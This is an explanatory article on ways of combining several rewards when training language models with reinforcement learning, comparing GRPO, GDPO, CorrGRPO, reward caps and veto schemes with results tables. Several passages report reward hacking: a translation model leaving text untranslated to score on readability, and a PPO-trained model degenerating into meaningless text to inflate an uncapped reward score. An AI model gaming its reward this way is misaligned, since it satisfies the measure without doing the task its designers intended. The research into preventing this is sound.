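1. The model writes a group of answers, for example 4 or 16.
2. The reward functions score each answer, and the algorithm adds up the weighted scores.
3. It subtracts the group's mean total from each total.
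4. It divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's totals.
5. It makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

The result of step 4 is the answer's advantage. For answer j with total Rⱼ,

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean(R)) / SD(R)

Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, because the top and bottom of this fraction both grow tenfold, but multiplying only one weight by ten or rescaling only one term does change them.

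The terms that vary most within a group therefore have the most influence, much as in the lung allocation score. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little influence on training.

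Researchers trained models to translate English into Japanese and Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model learned to leave text in English, because the readability formula for Japanese penalises difficult Japanese words and an English sentence contains none. One such output scored 0.99 for readability. In the Chinese task, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 14.7 to 68.7 per cent.

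### Normalising each reward separately

The NVIDIA study *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness of GRPO. Suppose that a model writes two answers and can earn two yes-or-no rewards. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Dividing each total's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages, and therefore the training signal, are the same even though the second answer leads by twice as much.

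GDPO normalises each reward before adding them up:

Aⱼ = Σ wᵢ·(rᵢⱼ − mean(rᵢ)) / SD(rᵢ)

where rᵢⱼ is the score of answer j on reward i. An answer that earns both rewards now gets 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41. One that earns a single reward gets 0.71, because a reward on which the answers tie adds nothing. A final step subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of questions, which stops the signals from growing with the number of rewards.

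Liu and colleagues also object that GRPO gives the same advantage to answers that reach the same total in different ways. In their example, each of three answers earns exactly one of two rewards, and they write that GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages. With equal weights, however, the advantages would all be zero, because each answer earns one reward and misses the other, so its two normalised scores cancel.

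GDPO does distinguish between answers with equal totals in other cases, and *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to apply it to continuous scores for image captions. The argument is weaker when experts have set the weights, because two answers with the same total are then equally good by the experts' own trade-offs, so an algorithm that prefers one of them is using a trade-off that nobody chose.

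### Results in tool calling and mathematics

The first test was tool calling, in which a model must pick the right software functions and write the calls in a fixed format. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
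| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without step 4 | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Leaving out the division in step 4 also distinguishes totals of (0, 1) from (0, 2), but the model trained this way never learned the format. One likely reason is that correctness can change the total by 6 points and format by only 1. Without the division, a group of answers that differ only in format produces a weak signal.

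In mathematics, an answer earned one reward for being correct and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, the results were:

| Model | Untrained: accuracy, too long | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

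Across three models and five problem sets, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons and less accurate in 4, and it exceeded the length limit less often in all 15. But on AIME, shortening the answers left every trained model less accurate than its untrained version.

### Halving the weight on length

During training, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness at first got worse. Liu and colleagues therefore tried to give correctness priority. They kept its weight at 1 and trained the 7B model with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They then repeated this with a conditional length reward, which rewards a short answer only if it is also correct. The table gives average accuracy over the five sets of problems, followed by the share of answers that were too long. The untrained model's figures are 68.0 and 54.2 per cent.

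| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3%, 0.9% | 68.8%, 0.2% | 68.3%, 10.7% | 70.4%, 4.9% |
| 0.75 | 67.8%, 1.0% | 68.7%, 0.5% | 70.0%, 14.6% | 70.4%, 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 68.7%, 0.9% | 68.6%, 0.5% | 70.4%, 17.1% | 70.8%, 12.3% |
| 0.25 | 68.8%, 2.1% | 69.3%, 1.6% | 70.6%, 20.2% | 71.2%, 13.8% |

With the ordinary length reward, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point and had no consistent effect on length. The share of overlong answers clearly rose only at 0.25, where it was still near 2 per cent.

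Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty. A model can easily learn to stop before 4,000 tokens but can't easily learn to solve more problems, so it takes the easy reward whatever the weight. It also helps to read the weight as the value of a swing. A designer who chose a length weight of 0.5 to put correctness first had made two short answers worth one correct answer. On AIME, GRPO made nearly all answers short and reduced accuracy from 55.4 to 50.2 per cent. Very roughly, then, shortening an answer loses 0.05 of a correct answer and gains the whole length weight. The gain is ten times the loss at a weight of 0.5 and five times at 0.25. The sum favoured short answers at every weight the team tried.

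The conditional reward changes this calculation. Let p be the probability that an answer is correct and w the weight on length. Giving a short answer has the higher expected reward if

p(short) + w > p(long) with the ordinary reward,
p(short)·(1 + w) > p(long) with the conditional reward.

A model might solve a hard problem 30 per cent of the time with a long answer and 10 per cent with a short one. At w = 0.25, the short answer has the higher expected reward under the ordinary scheme (0.35 against 0.30), but the long answer has the higher one under the conditional scheme (0.30 against 0.125). On an easy problem that the model solves 95 per cent of the time with a long answer and 94 per cent with a short one, the short answer earns more under both. The conditional reward therefore saves tokens mainly where short answers are almost as accurate as long ones, which fits the higher accuracy in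 the right half of the table.

Changing the weight also had more effect once the reward was conditional, but the effect was uneven. With GDPO on AIME, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 raised the share of overlong answers from 12.3 to 31.9 per cent, and lowering it further to 0.25 raised the share only to 32.8 per cent. Designers who want a particular balance would still have to train at several weights and compare the results.

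A conditional reward lacks the separate terms of a plain sum, since the value of brevity depends on correctness. But the rule that brevity counts only in correct answers is easy to read, and an expert can judge it without knowing any weights. Ye and colleagues use a similar rule for captions, rewarding good language only if the caption's length is within a set range of a reference caption's length.

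### What happens to the ranges that experts chose

Normalising each term separately stops a widely varying reward from dominating the others, but it also makes a term that barely varies as influential as one that varies widely. Within a group, a gain of one point on term i counts for wᵢ/SDᵢ, so the trade-off between two terms depends on how much the group's answers differ on each.

Suppose that correctness and format both have scores from 0 to 1 and equal weights, and that a model writes four answers:

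| Answer | Correctness | Format | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.28 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.30 | −0.32 | 0.79 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | −1.12 | −1.02 |

A is the best answer by a wide margin under the written weights. But GDPO reinforces C most, because the format scores are so close together that C's 0.10 lead on format counts for more than its 0.60 deficit on correctness.

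GDPO in effect replaces the experts' range with a new one for every question, based on the spread of that group's answers, but keeps the weight the same. Decision analysts would recognise this as a mistake, since a narrower range calls for a smaller weight. Extending the size range in the house example would have no effect under GDPO, because halving the scores also halves their standard deviation. This protects a project from careless edits to the ranges, but it also makes the experts' careful work on them pointless.

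With yes-or-no rewards, the effect depends on how rare a failure is. If 15 of 16 answers are short enough, the gap between a short and a long answer is 4 standard deviations. If 8 of the 16 are correct, the gap between a right and a wrong answer is about 2. At equal weights, the penalty for the one overlong answer is then twice the penalty for a wrong answer. That may be welcome if the rare failure is dangerous advice, but an equally rare missing heading gets the same extra penalty.

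GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so designers can still favour one term. But the weights then set the relative importance of one standard deviation of each term, which an expert who was asked about swings has not judged. MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues released a few months before GDPO, also normalises each reward separately but has no weights. They acknowledge that this can be a problem when priorities differ, as between safety and style.

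Small differences between answers may also be mostly noise, which dividing by the standard deviation enlarges. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under GRPO, the minimum squared error in the training signal is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so reducing the standard deviation to a tenth multiplies that minimum by a hundred. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO, relies on a small constant in the denominator to control terms that hardly vary. Such a constant helps only if the standard deviation of the scores is about as small as the constant. If the constant is one millionth, a term with a standard deviation of 0.001 still has 99.9 per cent of its full influence.

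*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, the division also speeds up learning by making steps larger on questions where large steps are safe. In tests on two sets of mathematics problems, it helped most in the middle of training.

### Fixed scales, and a method that keeps the weights

Designers can prevent one reward from dominating without recalculating the scale for every question. Ichihara and colleagues also estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and kept them fixed during training. The model didn't learn to exploit the readability reward, and it did only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. The researchers conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. Fixed scales can also help experts audit the objective, because designers can publish them next to the weights. But they may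 fit new data badly, which the researchers warn can make training unstable.

Correcting the reward also worked well. Adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language cut the share of non-Chinese translations from 68.7 to 1.2 per cent under GRPO, and from 5.6 to 0.6 per cent under MO-GRPO.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the weighted sum and change only the number that divides it. GRPO's standard deviation is the square root of the sum of all the variances and covariances of the weighted rewards, so one widely varying reward can determine it almost alone. In the team's example with three rewards, the third accounts for 14.17 of a sum of 15.55, or 91 per cent. CorrGRPO uses correlations instead:

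Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean(R)) / √(Σ ρᵢₖ)

where ρᵢₖ is the correlation between rewards i and k, and the sum includes each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. In the example, the denominator falls from 3.94 to 2.32, which makes every advantage in the group 1.7 times as large.

All the answers to a question share the same denominator, so CorrGRPO preserves their order and the ratios of the designers' weights. It changes only how much one question counts relative to another. A widely varying reward can therefore still dominate the total, and designers still have to choose sensible ranges. Unlike in GRPO, multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies the signal by ten, so it matters whether the weights add up to 1 or 100.

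Hu and colleagues trained models to write programs using seven rewards, weighted from 0.05 for correct formatting to 0.60 for passing all the tests. The figures are average percentages of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5B | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3B | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
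| 7B | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

CorrGRPO did best at every model size. GDPO clearly beat GRPO only with the largest model, so the advantage it had in Liu and colleagues' experiments doesn't hold for every mix of rewards.

### What a bound does under strong optimisation

Bounding a term limits how much a model can gain by exploiting it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, studied this with a neural reward model whose scores have no fixed upper limit. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. With uncapped scores, the reward kept rising while the answers degenerated, in one case into a string of technical words with almost no meaning. Capping the reward reduced the problem, and a lower cap reduced it further.

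Their own method replaces the score r with

σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the model before this training and σ is the sigmoid from the pairwise preference model. The result lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability that the reward model prefers the new answer. It rises fastest when the two answers are equally good, then levels off. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model before training, after an adjustment for length:

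| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the difference | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference | 70.8% |

The clipped score was also bounded, but its limits moved with the running mean. When the model learned to inflate its scores, the upper limit presumably rose too. Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum worked at first, but in a second round of training, quality declined with rescaling and not with the sigmoid. These comparisons suggest that a bound protects best when it is fixed.

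Designers also need to know where to set a term's upper bound. In Fu and colleagues' data, the reward model's preferences matched an outside judge's until its predicted probability that a response was better than the reference reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 above the reference's. Beyond that, higher scores were a poor guide to quality. Setting the bound near the point where a measure stops being reliable loses little useful information, but setting it lower removes the incentive for real improvements.

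The log-sigmoid in the table comes from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024). They consider two answers that beat a good reference answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Training on raw scores can increase the probability of the second answer relative to the first about tenfold, although people would hardly notice the difference between them. With log σ(r − r_ref), the factor is only 1.01.

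The log-sigmoid has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit, so a very bad score on one property can outweigh any number of good ones. Suppose one answer has a 0.9 probability of being helpful enough and a 0.9 probability of being harmless enough, while another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced answer scores higher. In the team's experiments, training on the transformed rewards produced models that were more helpful and more harmless than training on raw rewards did. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the log-sigmoid did much better than the raw score but did not stop the exploitation.

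Under GRPO, the sigmoid made less difference. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from about 68 to 52 per cent with the raw reward and ended near 62 per cent with the sigmoid. Qwen3 4B finished slightly higher with the raw reward, at 84 per cent compared with 81 per cent with the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues think the sigmoid mainly helps by steadying the critic, which GRPO doesn't have.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be another reason. If four answers score 0.990, 0.992, 0.994 and 0.996, they get the same advantages as answers that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The division restores differences that the sigmoid had flattened. A hard limit avoids this problem because all answers beyond it get the same score, which leaves no differences to restore. The bounded terms in an expert's objective therefore protect better in this kind of training if they reach their limit than if they only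 approach it.

Even below its limit, a term can take up effort that other terms need more. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) criticises plain sums for valuing a gain on a satisfactory term as much as a gain on an unacceptable one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, adapt GDPO to correct this by using the bounds. If s is a term's average score as a share of its range, they multiply the term's weight by

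(1 − s)^γ

where γ sets the strength of the correction. In the example with four answers, the average correctness is 0.45 and the average format score is 0.95. With γ = 1, the weights become 0.55 and 0.05, and the advantages before the batch step become 0.66 for A and −0.18 for C, which puts A back in first place.

On mathematics problems, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but in 10 of them more of its answers exceeded the length limit. In another experiment, with two or three training runs per method, it reached 49.9 per cent accuracy with an average of 856 tokens, compared with 42.6 per cent and 487 tokens for GDPO. The untrained model reached 47.8 per cent with 2,212 tokens.

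This method changes the weights throughout training, based partly on each term's upper bound. A term with an average score of 0.9 keeps a tenth of its weight if its range ends at 1, but more than half if the range is extended to 2. The formula treats the distance to the upper bound as room for improvement even when the bound is unreachable, so setting it too high keeps weight on a term that the model can no longer improve.

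## Objectives that depart from a fixed sum

Some choices stay out of reach of a weighted sum however carefully designers set the weights. Suppose that an optimiser can pick one of three designs, and that each term is a straight line:

| Design | Term 1 | Term 2 | Total with weights w and 1 − w | Total with square roots and equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | w | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 0.50 |
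| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.63 |

Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so A or B always beats C. An expert who prefers the balanced design cannot get it by adjusting the weights. If each term uses the square root of the level instead, C scores √0.4, or about 0.63, on both terms and wins for any w between about 0.37 and 0.63. The square root makes a rise from 0 to 0.4 worth more than a rise from 0.4 to 1, and an expert can judge whether that is right.

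Changing the shape of the utility curves keeps the objective a sum. Other designers have departed from the fixed sum. Some let the weights change with the situation, some multiply terms or cap the total, and some keep an opaque score and add a readable explanation of it.

### Compromises that no weights select

Design C loses because it lies below the straight line between A and B. Using A and B half the time each would average 0.5 on both terms, which is better than C on both. If only averages matter, as with a policy judged by national rates, it is right to reject C. But an engineer who has to build a single product can't average two designs, and may well want C.

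According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), every design on the Pareto front is optimal under some weights if the set of all achievable results and everything worse than them is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Without convexity, parts of the front can be unreachable. This happens in many applications, including topology optimisation, where engineers decide where to put material in a structure. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) gives an example with two goals in which the whole front bends inward, toward worse results, so weights can reach only its two ends.

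Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested such a front, with two costs between 0 and 1:

c₂ = 1 − 0.5·c₁ − 0.5·c₁²

He tried 99 weights on 10,001 designs, and the weighted sum always picked one of the two extreme designs. When the weight on c₁ goes from 0.49 to 0.51, the choice jumps from the design with the worst c₁ and the best c₂ to the one with the best c₁ and the worst c₂. The sum never picks the design with equal costs, about 0.56 each. An engineer tuning these weights would see no change in the chosen design until it switched to the opposite extreme.

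Frommann also tried a product of desirability scores, like Derringer and Suich's. Each cost gets the score 1 − c², and the total is a weighted geometric mean. This objective picked compromises and avoided both ends of the front, where one of the scores is zero. But the comparison changes two things at once, because the weighted sum had straight lines and the product had curves. The curves alone would have been enough. The sum

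w·(1 − c₁²) + (1 − w)·(1 − c₂²)

also picks a compromise on this front for every w between 0 and 1. Each curve is flat where its cost is zero, so at either end the optimiser gives up almost nothing by moving inwards, and the other cost falls.

With a free choice of curves, a sum can select any design on any Pareto front. Each curve only needs a step at the level the design reaches, so that the design passes every step and any rival falls short on at least one. But the same curves also have to give the right answer in every other choice, and they can't if the expert's preferences violate preferential independence.

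Another alternative is to state the objective as rules in words. In one of Frommann's versions, an expert names a reference design, and the rule is that a design is desirable if both of its costs are tolerable, meaning close to the reference. With this rule, the chosen designs followed the reference along almost the entire front above. When he added a rule that a design is undesirable if either cost is undesirable, the choices clustered narrowly in the middle of the front and hardly depended on the reference. When he instead used only the original rule and changed "desirable" to "tolerable", every choice went to one end of the front. An expert could read and approve each of these rules without foreseeing their combined effect.

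### What a veto would take

Compensation, where a gain on one term makes up for a loss on another, is harder to remove than a bad compromise. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. One version gives each a fixed weight. If the task has any positive weight and its value has no upper limit, a valuable enough task makes the agent almost certain to break the rule, whatever finite weight the rule has. This holds even in situations where people never approve of breaking it.

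When the terms are bounded, as they are in the criteria from Anthropic's constitution, a large enough weight can enforce a limit. If safety is all or nothing, any weight above 0.5 on safety ranks every safe option above every unsafe one.

This guarantee covers only certain outcomes. With a weight of 0.6, an option that is certainly safe and worthless in every other way scores 0.6. An option that violates safety with probability p and is perfect in every other way has an expected score of

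0.6·(1 − p) + 0.4

which is higher than 0.6 until p reaches two thirds. An optimiser that maximises the expected total would accept a 60 per cent chance of a violation. To rule out gambles with a 1 per cent chance, the weight would have to exceed 1/1.01, or about 0.99, leaving about 0.01 for everything else. The same figure applies if safety is a matter of degree and a loss of 0.01 on its scale should outweigh any gain elsewhere. As the loss gets smaller, the weight this requires approaches 1, so no weight below 1 gives a continuous term absolute priority.

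Adding terms to the objective can also remove the guarantee. If safety has a weight of 6 before normalisation and five other terms have a weight of 1 each, safety has more than half of the total. Two more terms of weight 1 bring the others to 7, and a sufficiently good unsafe option can then win, even though the edit left safety's original weight unchanged.

A product acts as a veto when a score is exactly zero, but it gives less protection close to zero. For example, an equally weighted geometric mean gives scores of 0.01 and 1 the same total as two scores of 0.1. It also can't rank options that each have at least one score of zero.

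Designers who want a real veto can use a rule that discards every unsafe option before the sum is computed. Brennan and colleagues also examine this choice. A hard prohibition makes sense where a single violation could end a deployment, and later training can't weaken the rule. But if the rule is mistaken, the agent can't learn from experience to act differently, and the mistake can have serious consequences.

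### Weights that change with the prompt

A chatbot should give safety a lot of weight when somebody asks about poisons and very little when somebody asks for help with algebra. A fixed weight is a compromise between the two. To avoid this, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights depend on the prompt.

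A language model with 8 billion parameters reads a prompt and an answer, and a linear layer on top of it predicts 19 ratings of the answer, such as its helpfulness, honesty, safety or code style. The team trained this layer on eight datasets of ratings, after rescaling all of them to run from 0 to 1. A smaller neural network, the gating network, then reads only the prompt and produces 19 weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The total for answer y to prompt x is

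R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x)·rᵢ(x, y)

where gᵢ is a weight and rᵢ a rating. The team fitted the gating network to pairwise preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, leaving the ratings unchanged.

The gating network doesn't take the answer as input, so two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights. For any one prompt, ArmoRM is therefore an ordinary weighted sum. It would still reject an answer like design C, and high helpfulness can still make up for low safety. Because the weights can change from one prompt to another, a reviewer has no single list to read and has to run the gating network on many prompts of each kind to check whether the weights make sense.

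The ratings also aren't quite what their names suggest. Most of them rose with verbosity, and weights that can't be negative could not cancel this out. The team therefore replaced each rating by

rᵢ − λᵢ·(verbosity rating)

and chose λᵢ so that the result had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. Suppose that λ is 0.5 for helpfulness. An answer with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity ends up with 0.35. An answer with 0.7 and 0.4 ends up with 0.50. The helpfulness term now ranks the less helpful answer first, which may be the right decision overall, but the reason for it is the other answer's length. Anyone who reads only the gating weights misses this penalty, whose size varies from prompt to prompt along with the weights. The term's range has changed as well, from 0 to 1 to −0.5 to 1.

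On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, ArmoRM scored 89.0. A conventional Bradley–Terry model of the same size scored 83.6, GPT-4 Turbo as a judge 84.2, and a 340-billion-parameter reward model 89.3. In 2024 this was strong evidence that a reward model can use named terms without losing accuracy. It is weaker evidence that changing the weights with the prompt helps, because ArmoRM was also trained on detailed ratings and the team didn't test a version with fixed weights.

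### Terms that emerge from training

ArmoRM needs ratings from people or language models on every attribute, while newer systems learn their terms from ordinary pairwise preferences. Each term, called an expert, is a separate scoring function on top of a shared language model, and a router sets the weights for each prompt. This design, a mixture of experts, has the same formula as ArmoRM, but its terms have no names, so someone has to work out afterwards what each expert does.

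In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), a different group from ArmoRM's, found that ordinary training leaves little to interpret, because the router spread its weight almost evenly and the experts mostly agreed with one another. They then added three penalties to the training objective. The first discourages the router from spreading its weight over many experts for a single prompt, the second discourages it from neglecting any expert across a batch of prompts, and the third penalises correlation between the experts' judgments. They call the result a sparse mixture.

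In a controlled test, the researchers trained five experts on forum questions about academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics, without giving the model the topic labels. They then checked whether the prompts for which an expert got the most weight came from a single topic. Another test used 20 experts and a large general dataset.

| Measure | One scoring function | Ordinary mixture | Sparse mixture |
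|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on forum questions | 70.7% | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| Share of an expert's top prompts on its main topic | | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on general data | 83.5% | 84.8% | 83.8% |
| Expert's lead over the average expert on its own prompts, general data | | 0.1 points | 15.1 points |

The more readable structure lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on the forum questions and 1.0 on the general data. Most of the loss on the forum questions was in the broad academic and professional categories, where the router often failed to give the most weight to the best expert. When it did weight the best expert most, the weights were easy to follow. For example, when one user asked whether there is a chemical reason to leave cut garlic for ten minutes before cooking it, the router gave 0.88 to the cooking expert and 0.12 to an expert that mostly handled science.

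The researchers also intervened on the weights. They trained ten experts on data where the preferred answer depends on an attribute such as clarity or creativity, and matched each attribute with an expert. Giving all the weight to the matched expert corrected more than 60 per cent of the comparisons that the model otherwise got wrong. Randomly chosen experts also changed many preferences, so some of the effect would have occurred with any expert, but the matched experts did better.

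Readable experts were also easier to recombine. The researchers adjusted only the router, using 50 examples of what a user wanted, such as humour or scientific rigour. Average accuracy over seven attributes rose by 25.8 points to 72.1 per cent for the sparse mixture, and by 9.6 points to 53.5 per cent for the ordinary one. ArmoRM gained only 0.6 points, reaching 42.9 per cent. Naming the terms evidently doesn't ensure that reweighting them can produce a new preference.

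### What an expert is consulted on, and what it prefers

A language model described each sparse expert using the prompts where that expert had the most weight. One description reads "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". A reviewer can learn from this when the expert has influence, but not which answers it favours. An expert on legal questions would have the same routing weights whether it rewarded citations of the law or reassurance.

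In a follow-up, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, looked for pairs of answers on which an expert makes a large difference to the result. For expert k, they calculated

πₖ(x)·|rₖ(x, y₁) − rₖ(x, y₂)|

where πₖ is the expert's weight for prompt x, and rₖ is its score for each of two answers. This is the same breakdown by term that explained House 3's lead over House 2. The researchers took the ten pairs with the largest contributions and had a language model describe what the expert favoured in them. They also moved the training penalties from the routing weights to the contributions.

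The descriptions now included preferences. On forum data, one expert favoured legal answers that cited statutes and gave steps to take, and another favoured "blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies". On the general data, one favoured long conversational answers over concise, direct ones. A developer would want to know about these last two before training a chatbot on the score. But three of the 20 experts on the general data got identical descriptions, about following a required format, so even this method left some terms indistinguishable.

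| Measure | Forum: routing weights | Forum: contributions | General: routing weights | General: contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reward model | 70.4% | 68.6% | 84.4% | 83.6% |
| Correlation of descriptions with behaviour on new examples | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Expert agrees with the whole model on its top examples | 61.6% | 92.9% | 87.9% | 97.4% |
| Removing the expert reverses the decision | 2.2% | 7.2% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

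The correlation for new examples is the best evidence in the table that the descriptions are informative. The rise in agreement is partly built into the method, because an expert that contributes a lot on a pair also moves the total in its own direction. The researchers found that agreement reached 99.8 per cent when they left out the penalties, because the experts were then nearly identical.

The last row matters most for an audit. Even on the examples chosen to show an expert's influence, removing that expert rarely changed which answer won, usually because the other experts preferred the same answer. Deleting an objectionable expert may therefore change very little, so a reviewer should compare the model's decisions before and after.

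### Safety as a factor in a robot's score

All of these models add up their terms once the weights are set. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, multiply as well. Their robots learn by imitating recorded movements, and the team wants to replace poor recordings with better ones. To compare short recordings, they measure five qualities from 0 to 1: progress on the task (P), whether the robot is working on the right object and goal (G), how well it grasps and places things (M), smoothness of execution (E) and safety (S). The score is

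(0.35·P + 0.30·G + 0.20·M + 0.15·E)·(0.35 + 0.65·S)

The first bracket is a weighted sum of bounded terms. The second is a factor that falls from 1 for a completely safe run to 0.35 for a completely unsafe one. The score is then capped at 0.339 if S is below 0.34, which the team classes as low, and at 0.666 if neither P nor G reaches 0.67, the threshold for high.

If a run succeeds in every other way but has a safety score of 0, the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0.35. Their product is 0.35, which the cap lowers to 0.339. The table compares this result with plain sums in which safety is a fifth term with a weight of 0.20 or 0.65, and the other four terms split the remaining weight in the same proportions as before.

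| Run | Robot score | Sum, safety weight 0.20 | Sum, safety weight 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success, S = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full success, S = 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Full success, S = 0 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 on everything else, S = 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 0 on everything else, S = 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

With a safety weight of 0.20, the unsafe success scores higher than the safe half-success. With a weight of 0.65, it scores lower, but a robot that safely achieves nothing now scores higher than one that succeeds with a safety score of 0.4. A weight of 0.5 avoids both results, but an unsafe success ties with a safe failure at 0.50. In any such sum, those two scores add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other, whereas in the robot score they add up to 0.339. The factor works like a softer version of the conditional length reward, which counted brevity only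 in correct answers.

The drawback is that the trade-offs are no longer constant. When the other three qualities are 0, a run with P = 1 and S = 0.5 scores 0.24, and one with less progress but more safety, P = 0.5 and S = 1, scores 0.18. The order reverses when the other three are all 1, with the safer run scoring 0.83 and the other 0.68. Preferential independence therefore fails, and no sum of five curves could reproduce the ranking.

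The formula is still short enough for an expert to check, and a few calculations show that safety affects the score least when the robot fails. If the first bracket is 0.1, going from completely safe to completely unsafe lowers the score from 0.10 to 0.035. If the first bracket is 0, a robot that knocks over a glass and one that does no harm both score 0. Someone who thinks a collision is equally bad whether the robot succeeds or fails would add a separate penalty for it.

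The caps also create jumps in the score. For an otherwise perfect run, raising S from 0 to 0.33 adds nothing, but raising it from 0.33 to 0.34 increases the score from 0.339 to 0.571. The cap of 0.666 applies only if P and G both fall short, so a run with G = 0 and full marks for everything else scores 0.70. The people who designed the measurements would have to say whether a robot can make full progress while pursuing the wrong goal, because that depends on how the two qualities are measured.

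### A total predicted separately from its terms

Unlike these formulas, opaque scores can reflect interactions that nobody thought to write down. This may partly explain why models trained with a judge that rated each answer against a whole rubric were better than models trained with an explicit sum. Some developers therefore let an opaque model produce the score and provide readable terms alongside it.

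Kong and colleagues' system works this way when it evaluates movements from video. The formula needs measurements from a real run, but the researchers want to judge movements from imagined videos that another model generates, so they trained a reward model to predict each of the five qualities as low, medium or high. A separate output of the same model predicts the total, and the system ranks movements by that output. Nothing forces the predicted total to match the five predicted qualities. The model could rate a movement's safety as low and still give it a total of 0.8, although the formula caps the total at 0.339 when safety is low. A reviewer can catch such cases by recalculating the total from the predicted qualities and looking at the largest discrepancies.

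Training on the five qualities improved the predicted total. The model identified the best of five candidate movements in 33.1 per cent of cases, compared with 31.0 per cent for a model trained on the total alone. When the researchers shuffled the labels for grasping, safety and smoothness, the figure fell to 29.2 per cent. The readable terms therefore helped the model learn, whether or not they explained its scores.

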